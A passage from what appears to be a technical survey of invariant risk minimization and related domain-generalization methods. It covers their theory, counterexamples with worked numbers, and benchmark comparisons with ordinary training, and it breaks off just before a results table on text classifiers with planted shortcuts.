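The objective is hard to optimize because checking the constraint means training a new classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. The distance between the environments' best classifiers is also a poor measure of how close Φ is to meeting the constraint. Suppose the representation is X₁ and cX₂, where c is a small number that training should reduce to zero. At v = 1, the best classifier gives cX₂ a weight of 0.5/c, which is 50 when c is 0.01. The distance between this classifier and the causal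 one therefore grows as c approaches zero.

The practical version, IRMv1, avoids retraining by fixing the classifier:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient at w = 1

Φ is now the whole model and outputs the prediction. The number w multiplies that output and is fixed at 1, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues call w a "dummy" classifier. The gradient ∇_w measures how the loss in environment e would change if w moved slightly away from 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In principle, fixing w doesn't limit the predictions the model can make, because Φ can absorb any rescaling. If w were free, training could make the penalty tiny without changing the predictions, by shrinking Φ and enlarging w.

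The gradient is zero in an environment if rescaling the predictions would not improve them there. For the pooled rule in the linear example, the derivative is +0.61 at v = 1 and −0.61 at v = 4. Making every prediction 15% smaller would lower the loss at v = 1, and making every prediction 5% larger would lower it at v = 4. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training leaves the rule unchanged. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.75.

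The causal rule has a penalty of zero. Its total error over the two environments is 5, compared with 1.43 for the pooled rule, so it scores better once λ is above about 4.8. The only other linear rule with zero penalty in both environments always predicts zero, and its total error is 10, so the causal rule is the best one when λ is very large. With more features than environments, many rules can have zero penalty, and some may use shortcuts.

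Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each environment, compute the model's predictions and multiply them by w = 1.
2. Compute the average loss for each environment.
3. Split each batch in half, compute the derivative of the loss with respect to w on each half, and multiply the two derivatives together. The product estimates the squared gradient without bias, whereas squaring a single noisy estimate would give too large a value on average.
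4. Add up the losses, plus λ times the products.
5. Update the weights of Φ to reduce this total, and leave w at 1.

The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for the linear example gives the penalty 100,000 times the weight of the loss.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) proves that a linear predictor that is invariant across the training environments will stay invariant in new ones. The proof requires that the average label for given causes stays the same everywhere and that the training environments differ enough from one another. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, the theorem needs more than d − r + d/r training environments, or more than 12 when d is 20 and r is 10. The paper has no such theorem for nonlinear models. Lopez-Paz, who helped to develop IRM, now describes the evidence that it improves on ordinary training as limited.

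### Other quantities to compare

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to IRM's condition, and each has its own assumption about what stays the same between environments.

| Method | What it equalizes or minimizes | What it needs for training | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | best classifier on top of the features | label and environment of each example | the average label for given causes is the same everywhere |
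| V-REx | average loss in each environment | label and environment | the label is equally hard to predict everywhere |
| Domain-adversarial training | distribution of the features | environment of each example, labels from at least one environment | the classes and their useful features are equally common everywhere |
| Class-conditional alignment | distribution of the features within each class | label and environment | each class contains the same mix of examples everywhere |
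| Gradient matching | direction of the loss gradient | label and environment | changes that help in every training environment also help in new ones |
| Group DRO | largest loss in any group (minimized) | label and group | new data are a mixture of the training groups |

None of these methods needs to know the environment or group of an example at test time.

**Group DRO and V-REx.** Both methods look only at how large the loss is in each environment or group. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted for large neural networks, minimizes the loss of the worst group:

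minimize max_g R_g(f)

where R_g(f) is the loss of model f in group g. During training, each group has a weight, which grows faster the higher the group's loss is, and the model's updates are proportional to these weights. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes V-REx, which penalizes differences between the losses of m environments:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

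With β = 0 this is ordinary training, and a very large β makes equal losses across environments the main goal. A model can equalize its losses by doing worse in the environment where it was doing best.

Suppose a model can use one of two rules. The shortcut is wrong on 5% of examples in one dataset and 15% in another, while the true feature is wrong on 20% in both. Ordinary training selects the shortcut because its average error is only 10%. Group DRO also selects it if each dataset is a group, because the shortcut's worst error is 15%. With error rates as the losses, V-REx selects the true feature once β is above 80. A related version extrapolates the trend between the datasets. If it gives the second dataset a weight of 2 and the first a weight of −1, the shortcut's error is 2 × 15% − 5% = 25%, above the true feature's 20%.

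Group DRO would train a model to use the true feature if its groups separated the counterexamples from the other examples, because the shortcut is wrong on every counterexample. This is why Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups by label and shortcut value, which requires someone to know the shortcut and record it for every training example. Group DRO also needs strong regularization in large networks, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. On the celebrity portraits, Group DRO initially had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. Increasing weight decay a thousandfold raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%.

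In the linear example, neither method finds the causal rule. Group DRO with one group per environment gives the coefficients 0.2 and 0.8, which are the best for the noisier environment and rely on X₂ even more than the pooled rule does. V-REx with a very large β predicts that Y equals X₂, because this rule has an error of 1 in both environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal losses identify the causes under conditions that exclude this example: the model's inputs include all the causes, the environments change only the inputs, and the label is equally hard to predict for every input.

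V-REx has an advantage over IRM when environments differ only in how often each input occurs. The best classifier on the full input is then the same in every environment, so IRM has nothing to correct, while V-REx still gives more weight to the environments where the model's loss is high.

**Matching the features.** *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a network with three parts: a feature extractor Φ, a label classifier w and an environment classifier D, which tries to tell from the features where an example came from. D learns to reduce its own error, while Φ learns to increase it:

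min over Φ and w, max over D: L_label(w∘Φ) − λ L_env(D∘Φ)

Each L is an average loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trains all three parts together by placing a "gradient reversal layer" between Φ and D. The layer passes the features to D unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back to Φ. If training succeeds, the features have the same distribution in every environment, so D can do no better than guess.

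The method removes dataset identity from the features, but it can also remove the true feature. Edema is much more common in CheXpert than in NIH, but a model with perfectly matched features would have to diagnose it equally often in both. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a case where half of the examples are positive in the first environment and 90% in the second. With matched features, a classifier that is perfect in the first environment must label half of the examples negative in the second, where only 10% are negative, so its accuracy there is at most 60%. (They give this limit as 20%, which is too low.) A classifier trained only on the first environment, without matching, would have worked in both.

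Class-conditional alignment avoids this problem by matching the features separately within each class. For every label y and every pair of environments e and e′, it requires:

P(Φ(Xᵉ) | Yᵉ = y) = P(Φ(Xᵉ′) | Yᵉ′ = y)

The class-conditional condition has the same form as the one Veitch and colleagues derived for labels that cause the text. It suits stable anti-causal features, which IRM can reject. The lung shadow in the edema example can meet this condition, but it fails IRM's because a patient with the shadow is much more likely to have edema in CheXpert than in NIH. If the label rates are equal across datasets, any features that meet the class-conditional condition also meet IRM's.

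However, the mix of examples within a class can also change. If one hospital's pneumonia patients are more severely ill than another's, a feature that measures severity has a different distribution among them, and class-conditional alignment penalizes it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for inputs with finitely many possible values and labels with random errors. If only the input frequencies change, class-conditional alignment almost always rules out every useful representation that meets IRM's condition.

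**Matching the gradients.** Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, compare how each environment would change the model. If Gᵢ is the gradient of the loss in environment i with respect to all the model's weights, and there are S environments, they minimize

average loss − γ × average of Gᵢ · Gⱼ over pairs of environments

where γ sets the strength of the second term. A positive product means that a small step that reduces the loss in one environment also reduces it in the other.

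Optimizing the products directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Shi and colleagues use an approximation called Fish. It copies the model, updates the copy on a batch from each environment in turn, in random order, and then moves the original model part of the way towards the copy. They prove that when the steps are small, this adds a term to the ordinary update that favors larger products.

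A simple example of gradient matching uses four yes-or-no features. One is stable and gives 93% accuracy in every environment. Each of the two training environments also has its own shortcut, which gives 97% accuracy there but fails in the test environment. A linear model with ordinary training used both shortcuts and scored 97% in training but 57% in the test. With gradient matching, the model gave the stable feature the largest weight and scored 93% in both training and the test.

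An earlier method, IGA, penalizes the variance of the gradients between environments. Shi and colleagues point out that this penalty is zero for any model that minimizes the loss in every training environment, even one that uses shortcuts, because all its gradients are zero. *Fishr* (2021) instead measures the variance of the gradients within each environment and matches these variances across environments, which makes it behave like V-REx with a separate adjustment for each feature.

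### Where the environments come from

All these methods depend on how the data is divided into environments, and Lopez-Paz calls the lack of a recipe for choosing them a central obstacle. Splitting one dataset randomly in half doesn't help, because every correlation is equally strong in both halves.

Splitting the data by a consequence of the label can make the causal rule look unstable. Suppose we split the data in the linear example by whether X₂ is positive. Among the examples with positive X₂, those with a low X₁ mostly have positive noise in Y, since otherwise X₂ would probably have been negative. The relation between X₁ and Y therefore differs between the two parts. The split has created the same selection effect as in the film example.

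Peters and colleagues show that splitting data into environments preserves the causal relation if the split uses a variable that the label does not influence, such as one measured before the label arose. Hospital and year of collection often qualify, but hospital does not if patients choose it because of their illness. The shortcut's correlation with the label must also differ between environments. If 95% of waterbirds have water behind them in every environment, comparing environments cannot reveal that the background is a shortcut, and only a method that uses recorded backgrounds, such as Group DRO, can reduce the model's reliance on it.

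## When invariance training still accepts a shortcut

Even when every shortcut feature changes between environments, some combination of those features may stay the same, and an invariance method will then accept it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments it takes to rule this out.

### Counting environments

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input contains two kinds of feature:

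invariant features = y × μ_c + noise of variance σ_c²
environmental features = y × μₑ + noise of variance σₑ²

Each μ is a list of means, one per feature, and the noise is Gaussian. The values of μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μₑ and σₑ² can change. The learner receives only a mixture of all the features, which it could in principle unmix. It has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the training objective, not a small sample.

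Suppose there are E environments and d environmental features. For linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that IRM's success depends on which number is larger:

- If E > d, every representation that meets IRM's constraint and predicts anything at all ignores the environmental features. The only exceptions are unlikely coincidences among the means and variances.
- If E ≤ d and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation uses environmental features, meets the constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor based on the invariant features alone. IRM's solution therefore relies on environmental features.

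The smallest interesting case has two environments and two environmental features, whose means are (1, 2) in the first environment and (2, 1) in the second. It also has one invariant feature with mean 1, and all the noise has variance 1. The best weight for a feature with mean m and variance s² is 2m/s², so the best weight for the first environmental feature is 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second. For the second feature, it is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second. Because each feature's best weight changes between environments, IRM would reject either feature alone.

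Their sum divided by √2, however, has mean 3/√2 = 2.12 and variance 1 in both environments. Its best weight is 4.24 in both, so it passes. In a new environment with means (−1, −2), it points the wrong way:

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy when the means are (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Combination of environmental features | 98% | 2% |
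| Both | 99% | 7% |

The last row comes from adding the invariant feature, multiplied by its best weight of 2, to the combination, multiplied by 4.24. For a positive example, the total has mean 2 + 9 = 11 and standard deviation √(4 + 18) = 4.69 in training, so it is above zero 99% of the time. In the new environment, its mean is 2 − 9 = −7, so it is above zero only 7% of the time.

Ordinary training finds the same predictor here. The two environmental features are interchangeable in the pooled data, so the best linear classifier gives them equal weights. V-REx, domain-adversarial training and class-conditional alignment would also accept this predictor, because the equally weighted combination of the two features has the same distribution in both environments, for each label and overall.

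A third environment with means (1, 0) rules out the combination. The combination's mean there is 0.71, so its best weight is 1.41 instead of 4.24, and no other mixture of the two features passes in all three environments. But the combination would still pass if the third environment had means (3, 0), because the two features would still add up to 3 on average.

The theorem requires slightly fewer environments than the one by Arjovsky and colleagues. In the earlier example, where the representation keeps 10 of 20 dimensions, it requires 11 environments instead of 13. More importantly, it shows what happens when there are too few. Photographs may differ between sources in hundreds of ways, while the chest X-ray studies described earlier had four collections.

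Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on artificial data with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental features allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With fewer than seven environments, IRM usually did about as well as ordinary training and failed just as badly when they reversed the environmental means. With seven or more, IRM did much better after the reversal, but it often fell back to the ordinary solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty's weight and the learning rate.

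An invariant feature in this model need not be a cause of the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the data look the same whether the label produces the invariant features or those features produce the label. With enough environments, IRM recovers the features that have a stable relation to the label, and these may include its effects as well as its causes.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

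If the features mix in a non-linear way, having more environments than environmental features is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that behaves well wherever there is training data:

1. In the space of environmental features, draw a ball around the mean of each label in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
2. For an input inside any ball, output only the invariant features.
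3. For an input outside every ball, output all the features.
4. On top of these features, use the classifier that ordinary training would choose.

Suppose there are 100 environmental features, each with variance 1, and every ball has a radius of 14.1. By the bound in the proof, at most four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. IRM's penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is close to zero. On the few examples outside, the predictor has a lower loss than the invariant one, so it can score better on IRM's objective.

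In a new environment whose means are 20 units from the centre of every ball, a typical example is about 22 units from each centre. Nearly all of the examples therefore fall outside the balls, where the predictor classifies them as a classifier from ordinary training would. If the environmental features' correlation with the label reverses strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. This result also assumes that the classifier from ordinary training works reasonably well in each training environment.

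The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that IRM's objective does not distinguish it from a good one, but not that gradient descent would find it. A rule with a separate region for each dataset would be an odd thing for a network to learn. The construction also needs training and test environments that barely overlap. It would fail if the training environments covered all the conditions the model might encounter, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ordinary training or Group DRO would then do as well as IRM.

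### What the practical penalty misses

These theorems concern environments that are too few or too narrow. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can also fail in a way that no number of environments is guaranteed to fix. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling a model's predictions would lower the loss, while full IRM checks every possible change to the classifier.

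Their example has two input bits, which stand for the shape and colour of a digit. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees with it in a fraction β of the examples, with β = 0.20 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. A model outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For large penalties, IRMv1 approaches the third solution below:

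| Method | Size of output when shape and colour agree | Size of output when they disagree | Training losses | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Full IRM would rule out its solution, because when shape and colour disagree, no single output is best in both environments. In those cases, the average label, counted as positive when it matches the shape, is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other.

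The algebra explains why IRMv1 accepts it. Call the two output sizes a and b, and let the output always have the sign that shape indicates. Rescaling does not help if the average squared output equals the average of output times label:

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

Both sides are linear in β, so a pair that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. One such pair is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour, and another is a = 0.96 and b = 0.29. Adding environments cannot eliminate the second pair, but it can change which pair has the lower training loss. The pair that ignores colour has the lower loss only if the average β is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

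In this example the failure affects the models' confidence but not their accuracy. All three models follow shape and are right 90% of the time, even at β = 0.9. When Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training, rather than the higher loss expected from the algebra. On the proportions Arjovsky and colleagues used, IRMv1 did clearly better than ordinary training.

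Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the problem to the average squared output in IRMv1's condition. Because this average can differ between environments, the condition does not require any quantity to be equal across environments. They propose requiring the average of output times label to be equal across environments instead. In the two-bit example, this requirement rejects IRMv1's solution, for which the average is 0.70 in one environment and 0.67 in the other. It accepts the rule that ignores colour, for which the average is 0.64 in both.

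Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear models, their condition removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough. The required number of environments is the same as before, and their condition would also accept the combination in the two-environment example.

Full IRM can also fail. Kamath and colleagues describe a case with two features, each of which has a stable relation to the label, where no invariant predictor can use both. IRM picks the one with the lower training loss. That feature is rarely zero in training, but in a new environment it can be zero for almost every example, and it then provides almost no information about the label. The other feature would have predicted the label equally well in every environment.

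Kamath and colleagues also asked when an invariance found in training carries over to new environments. Suppose the input can take only finitely many values, and each environment's probabilities are analytic functions of a few parameters. An analytic function's values in one small region determine its values everywhere. Then almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify what is invariant across the whole family. If the functions are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

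Two environments can suffice here, even though the linear theorem requires more than d. Finitely many input values allow only finitely many representations, so an accidental match between two environments is unlikely. Continuous features, by contrast, can be mixed in any proportion, so a combination can be tuned until it matches, as in the two-environment example.

All these results assume exact knowledge of each environment, but random variation in a finite sample makes every relation look slightly unstable. Kamath and colleagues took three environments where strict versions of IRM work and changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point. The version that checks only rescaling, with no tolerance for error, then accepted only a model that always outputs zero. A finite penalty tolerates small violations, but nobody has a principled way to set its size.

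### Matching classes that contain different examples

When the mix of examples within a class changes between environments, class-conditional alignment can accept a shortcut as well as reject a useful feature. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, show this with a hidden causal feature c, which makes the label positive whenever c is at least zero. The model sees two numbers:

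x₁ = c + s
x₂ = s

The shift s is 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 0 in the test. The values of c are spread evenly over these ranges:

| Environment | s | c for positive examples | c for negative examples | x₁ for positive examples | x₁ for negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
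| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

The shift exactly cancels the difference in c between the two training environments, so x₁ passes the alignment test. A classifier that calls an example positive when x₁ is at least 1.5 is always right in training, but at test time it finds only a quarter of the positive examples and its accuracy is 62.5%. A classifier using x₁ − x₂, which equals c, would be 100% accurate in every environment. But x₁ − x₂ fails the alignment test because positive examples have larger values of c in the first training environment than in the second. IRM accepts both x₁ and x₁ − x₂, since each allows a single classifier to be perfect in both training environments, so it doesn't favor x₁ − x₂ over the shortcut.

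Mahajan and colleagues prove that alignment works as intended when the causal feature has the same distribution within each class in every environment, but even that may not be enough in practice. They used data like that of Shah and colleagues, with a simple feature and a more complex one that alternates in bands. Noise affected the simple feature in no examples in one training environment, 10% of examples in the other and all test examples, while the complex feature stayed equally reliable. Ordinary training scored 57.6% in the test, and three class-conditional methods scored between 55.9% and 64.7%. A network can shift its representation of the simple feature until each class matches across environments, so it can satisfy the alignment penalty without learning the complex feature.

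Mahajan and colleagues propose matching individual examples instead of whole classes. Two photographs of the same object from different environments share their causal features, so the model should represent them identically. Test accuracy rose to 77.8% when they matched examples by the true value of the complex feature, but developers usually don't know that value. They also prove that the causal features cannot be identified from the inputs, labels, environments and objects alone, because different choices of causal feature can produce the same data.

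### Adding an information bottleneck

Another way to address these failures is to make the model use less information. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) begin with tasks where the causal features completely determine the label, as an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow. IRM can fail on such tasks even with infinitely many environments.

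Suppose shape x₁ is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and background x₂ matches it 90% of the time. Consider the rule

predict 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

The rule gives the right answer for all four combinations of shape and background, so it makes no errors in any environment where the background x₂ is 0 or 1, and reweighting the features couldn't improve its accuracy. But in a new environment where x₂ is 3, the rule predicts 1 whatever the shape.

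An information bottleneck favours the representation that carries the least information about the input among those that predict well. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ takes four values and carries 1.47 bits, while x₁ alone carries 1 bit and predicts equally well. The bottleneck therefore removes the background. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues add the variance of the model's output to the IRMv1 objective as a substitute for the output's information content.

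A model trained with a bottleneck but no invariance condition can learn the shortcut. Suppose the label depends on two causal bits together, and a single spurious bit predicts it more accurately in training than they do. Using the spurious bit then gives both a shorter representation and better predictions. IRM's constraint excludes that bit if its accuracy differs between environments. Neither method replaces the other, and Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both when nobody knows whether the causal features fully determine the label.

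When the causal features fully determine the label, the combined method provably finds a predictor that works in every allowed environment, without a minimum number of training environments. The proof assumes that new environments may contain new values of the spurious features but not of the causal ones, and that in training the spurious features are linear functions of the causal features plus noise. Some restriction on the causal features is unavoidable. If the training data has a gap between the two classes, several boundaries fit in the gap, and no algorithm can determine which one is right for new examples that fall there. For linear regression where the causal features only partly determine the label, the proof still requires more than twice as many environments as the input has dimensions.

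Ahuja and colleagues got uneven results from adding the bottleneck. On an artificial classification task with three environments, it reduced the error rate from 42% to zero for ordinary training and from 45% to zero for IRM. With six environments, the error rate with the bottleneck was 2% for ordinary training but 43% for IRM. They suggest that better tuning might help IRM with the bottleneck. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) also reports experimental support for this version of IRM.

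A shortcut can also carry less information than the causal feature. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example in which the label is the sign of the causal feature:

| Environment | Shortcut | Causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | always −2 | −3 or −1 |
| Training 2 | always 2 | 1 or 3 |
| New | always 1 | −1 or 3 |

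The shortcut here is dataset identity, as it was for the early COVID-19 models, and its sign predicts every training label. It is constant within each environment, so it carries no information there, and the information bottleneck favors it over the causal feature. In the new environment, the shortcut's sign predicts the wrong label half the time.

In a second example by Deng and Jia, the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in both training environments, so comparing them does not expose it. The shortcut has two values in each environment and the causal feature has six, so the bottleneck again selects the shortcut. When the shortcut's relation to the label reverses, every prediction based on it is wrong. Deng and Jia's own method can work with a single environment, but it needs counterfactual information about how changing a feature would affect the label.

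### Recovering invariant features from fewer environments

IRM needs more than d environments, but other methods can need fewer under stronger assumptions. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) compares each class's average features across environments to find the directions that vary, which a model can then avoid. With k classes, each additional environment can reveal up to k new directions, so the method needs about d/k + 1 environments. For 100 spurious features and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101.

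The reduction depends on the class means moving in directions that aren't parallel. In the two-environment example, the mean of the positive examples moves from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the mean of the negative examples moves from (−1, −2) to (−2, −1). These movements are parallel, so the second class adds no new information.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) presents an algorithm that matches feature distributions in several rounds. The number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, so doubling those features would add a fixed number of environments instead of doubling them. The proof covers linear data under what the paper calls "fairly special assumptions". Both methods aim to recover the invariant features, but neither establishes whether those features cause the label.

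### Guarantees for most new environments

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that the training environments are a random sample from a larger population, such as all the hospitals in a country, and that at least one available model has an acceptable error in every environment of that population. The learner must find a model whose error is below a threshold τ in all but a small fraction of the population, whichever features the model uses.

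Its method chooses the model whose highest error in any training environment is lowest, which is Group DRO with each environment as a group. Ordinary training on the pooled data can fail to find this model. Suppose one model is wrong 30% of the time in every environment, and another is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second because its average error is only 25%.

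How many environments the learner needs depends on how freely the available models can do well in some environments and badly in others. Dwork and colleagues say that the models shatter a set of environments if, for every way of splitting the set into two parts, some model has an error below τ − α throughout the first part and above τ throughout the second. Here α is a margin between good and bad performance. The domain shattering dimension D is the size of the largest set that the models can shatter. With n training environments and enough data from each, the fraction of the population where the chosen model exceeds τ is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

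(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Apart from the log² n factor, no method can do much better in general, though the proof adds some environments to the population and uses a stricter error threshold.

The dimension D can be as low as 1 if the environments are all similar. At worst it is about log(1/α) times the models' VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one, so the general guarantee can also require a number of environments roughly proportional to the number of features.

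Each environment must also supply enough examples to estimate every model's error. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes that the number needed per environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments, down to a fixed minimum. Its proof relies on the false assumption that one model trained on all the environments fits each at least as well as a model trained on that environment alone. If every label is positive in one environment and negative in another, any single model has an average error of 50%, but the claimed bound shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. The proof in Zheng's *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) is also faulty. Both papers' bounds include a term for the distance between the training and test environments, which more training data cannot reduce.

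The guarantee from Dwork and colleagues does not require the chosen model to use causal features, or even invariant ones. Suppose a learner can choose between only two rules. One rule uses the true feature and is wrong 20% of the time in every hospital. The other uses the shortcut and is wrong 5% of the time in most hospitals and 60% of the time in the rest. The goal is an error rate below 30% in at least 90% of hospitals.

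If the shortcut fails in 10% of hospitals, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, in which case the learner chooses the true feature. If the shortcut fails in only 1% of hospitals, the same sample has a 75% chance of including none, in which case the learner chooses the shortcut. The shortcut still meets the training goal because it works in 99% of hospitals, but patients in the remaining 1% get a wrong diagnosis more often than a right one.

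## Experiments comparing invariance training with ordinary training

Theory shows that invariance methods can fail, but experiments are needed to compare them with ordinary training on real data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that published comparisons were hard to interpret because they used different datasets, networks and tuning. The paper introduced DomainBed, a test suite that runs every method under the same conditions.

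The first version of DomainBed had seven image datasets, each divided into environments. In one dataset, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM, Group DRO and domain-adversarial training. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others with 20 random choices of settings, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

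In the hidden environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, and CORAL, the best method, 67.2%. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts). They add that the same techniques might improve other methods, so some of the newer methods' reported advantage may have come from comparing them with weak versions of ordinary training.

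WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, used seven datasets from practical applications, including satellite images, molecules and product reviews. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither IRM nor CORAL beat ordinary training on any of them. On images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, both were less accurate than ordinary training at finding tumours, by more than ten percentage points.

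Zhang and colleagues ran their own comparison on the four chest X-ray collections described earlier. They trained networks on two US collections and tested them on PadChest, which comes from Spain. Ordinary training had an average AUC of 0.862 over eight labels, and the seven other methods scored between 0.794 and 0.857. A network trained on PadChest itself scored 0.894, so a better result was possible. In a second experiment, on predicting deaths in intensive care, ordinary training on three groups of US hospitals did at least as well in a fourth region as training on that region's own patients (0.879 and 0.852). Ordinary training therefore showed no loss in the new region that an invariance method could correct, and strengthening the invariance penalty lowered the AUC.

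Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of their seven datasets, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how a picture relates to its label. Such benchmarks may therefore not test for shortcuts at all. In 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues still described IRM's practical effectiveness as heavily debated.

### Choosing settings without test data

Developers must choose settings for every method, such as the learning rate and the weight of the invariance penalty. They usually keep the settings that give the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, but this can favour models that rely on the shortcut.

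*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, by Dranker, He and Belinkov, describes an artificial task in which the true rule compared two letters. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, so the rule agreed with them 75% of the time. An extra letter agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
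|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.3% | 0% |
| IRM | 75.4% | 100% |

A developer who compared these two models on more data from the training environments would choose the one that is always wrong in the test. Holding out a whole training environment would not help, because the extra letter is more accurate than the true rule in both training environments.

DomainBed shows the same problem on coloured digits. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they chose settings using labelled data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. They do not consider this second rule valid for benchmarking because it requires access to the test environment. Even under this rule, ordinary training did better on the other six datasets, averaging 70.7% against 69.0% for IRM. They conclude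 that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

How the settings are chosen can matter more than the training method. Zhang and colleagues added a corrupted copy of the label to the intensive care data. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. When they chose settings on the training regions, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.305 and IRM 0.347. When they instead used a separate group of patients for whom the copy was wrong half the time, the AUCs rose to 0.678 and 0.733. Changing how the settings were chosen therefore added almost 0.4, compared with about 0.05 for changing the method. Both methods remained well below the 0.871 that ordinary training reached without the corrupted copy.

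Zhang and colleagues designed that validation group to fall between the training and test regions, so a real validation hospital may be less informative. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues used the same tumour images as WILDS and found essentially no correlation between a model's accuracy at the validation hospital and at the test hospital. On coloured digits, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.98, depending on the method.

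### Text classifiers with planted shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues obtained much better results for IRM. They used DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They froze DistilBERT's weights and trained only a linear classifier on top, so ordinary training and IRM adjusted the same weights.

The three tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, to sort news articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, the researchers created a shortcut in three ways, following the three mechanisms described at the start of this report:

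- **Label causes the feature.** They inserted a word chosen by the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test. They also gave 20% of the training examples wrong labels.
- **Common cause.** A hidden variable changed some training labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always in the test.
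- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing feature predicted the label. This feature was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two tasks. Typical examples, such as helpful reviews with high ratings, made up 70% and 90% of the two training environments and none of the test.

The table gives accuracy on new data like the training data and on data where the shortcut was reversed.

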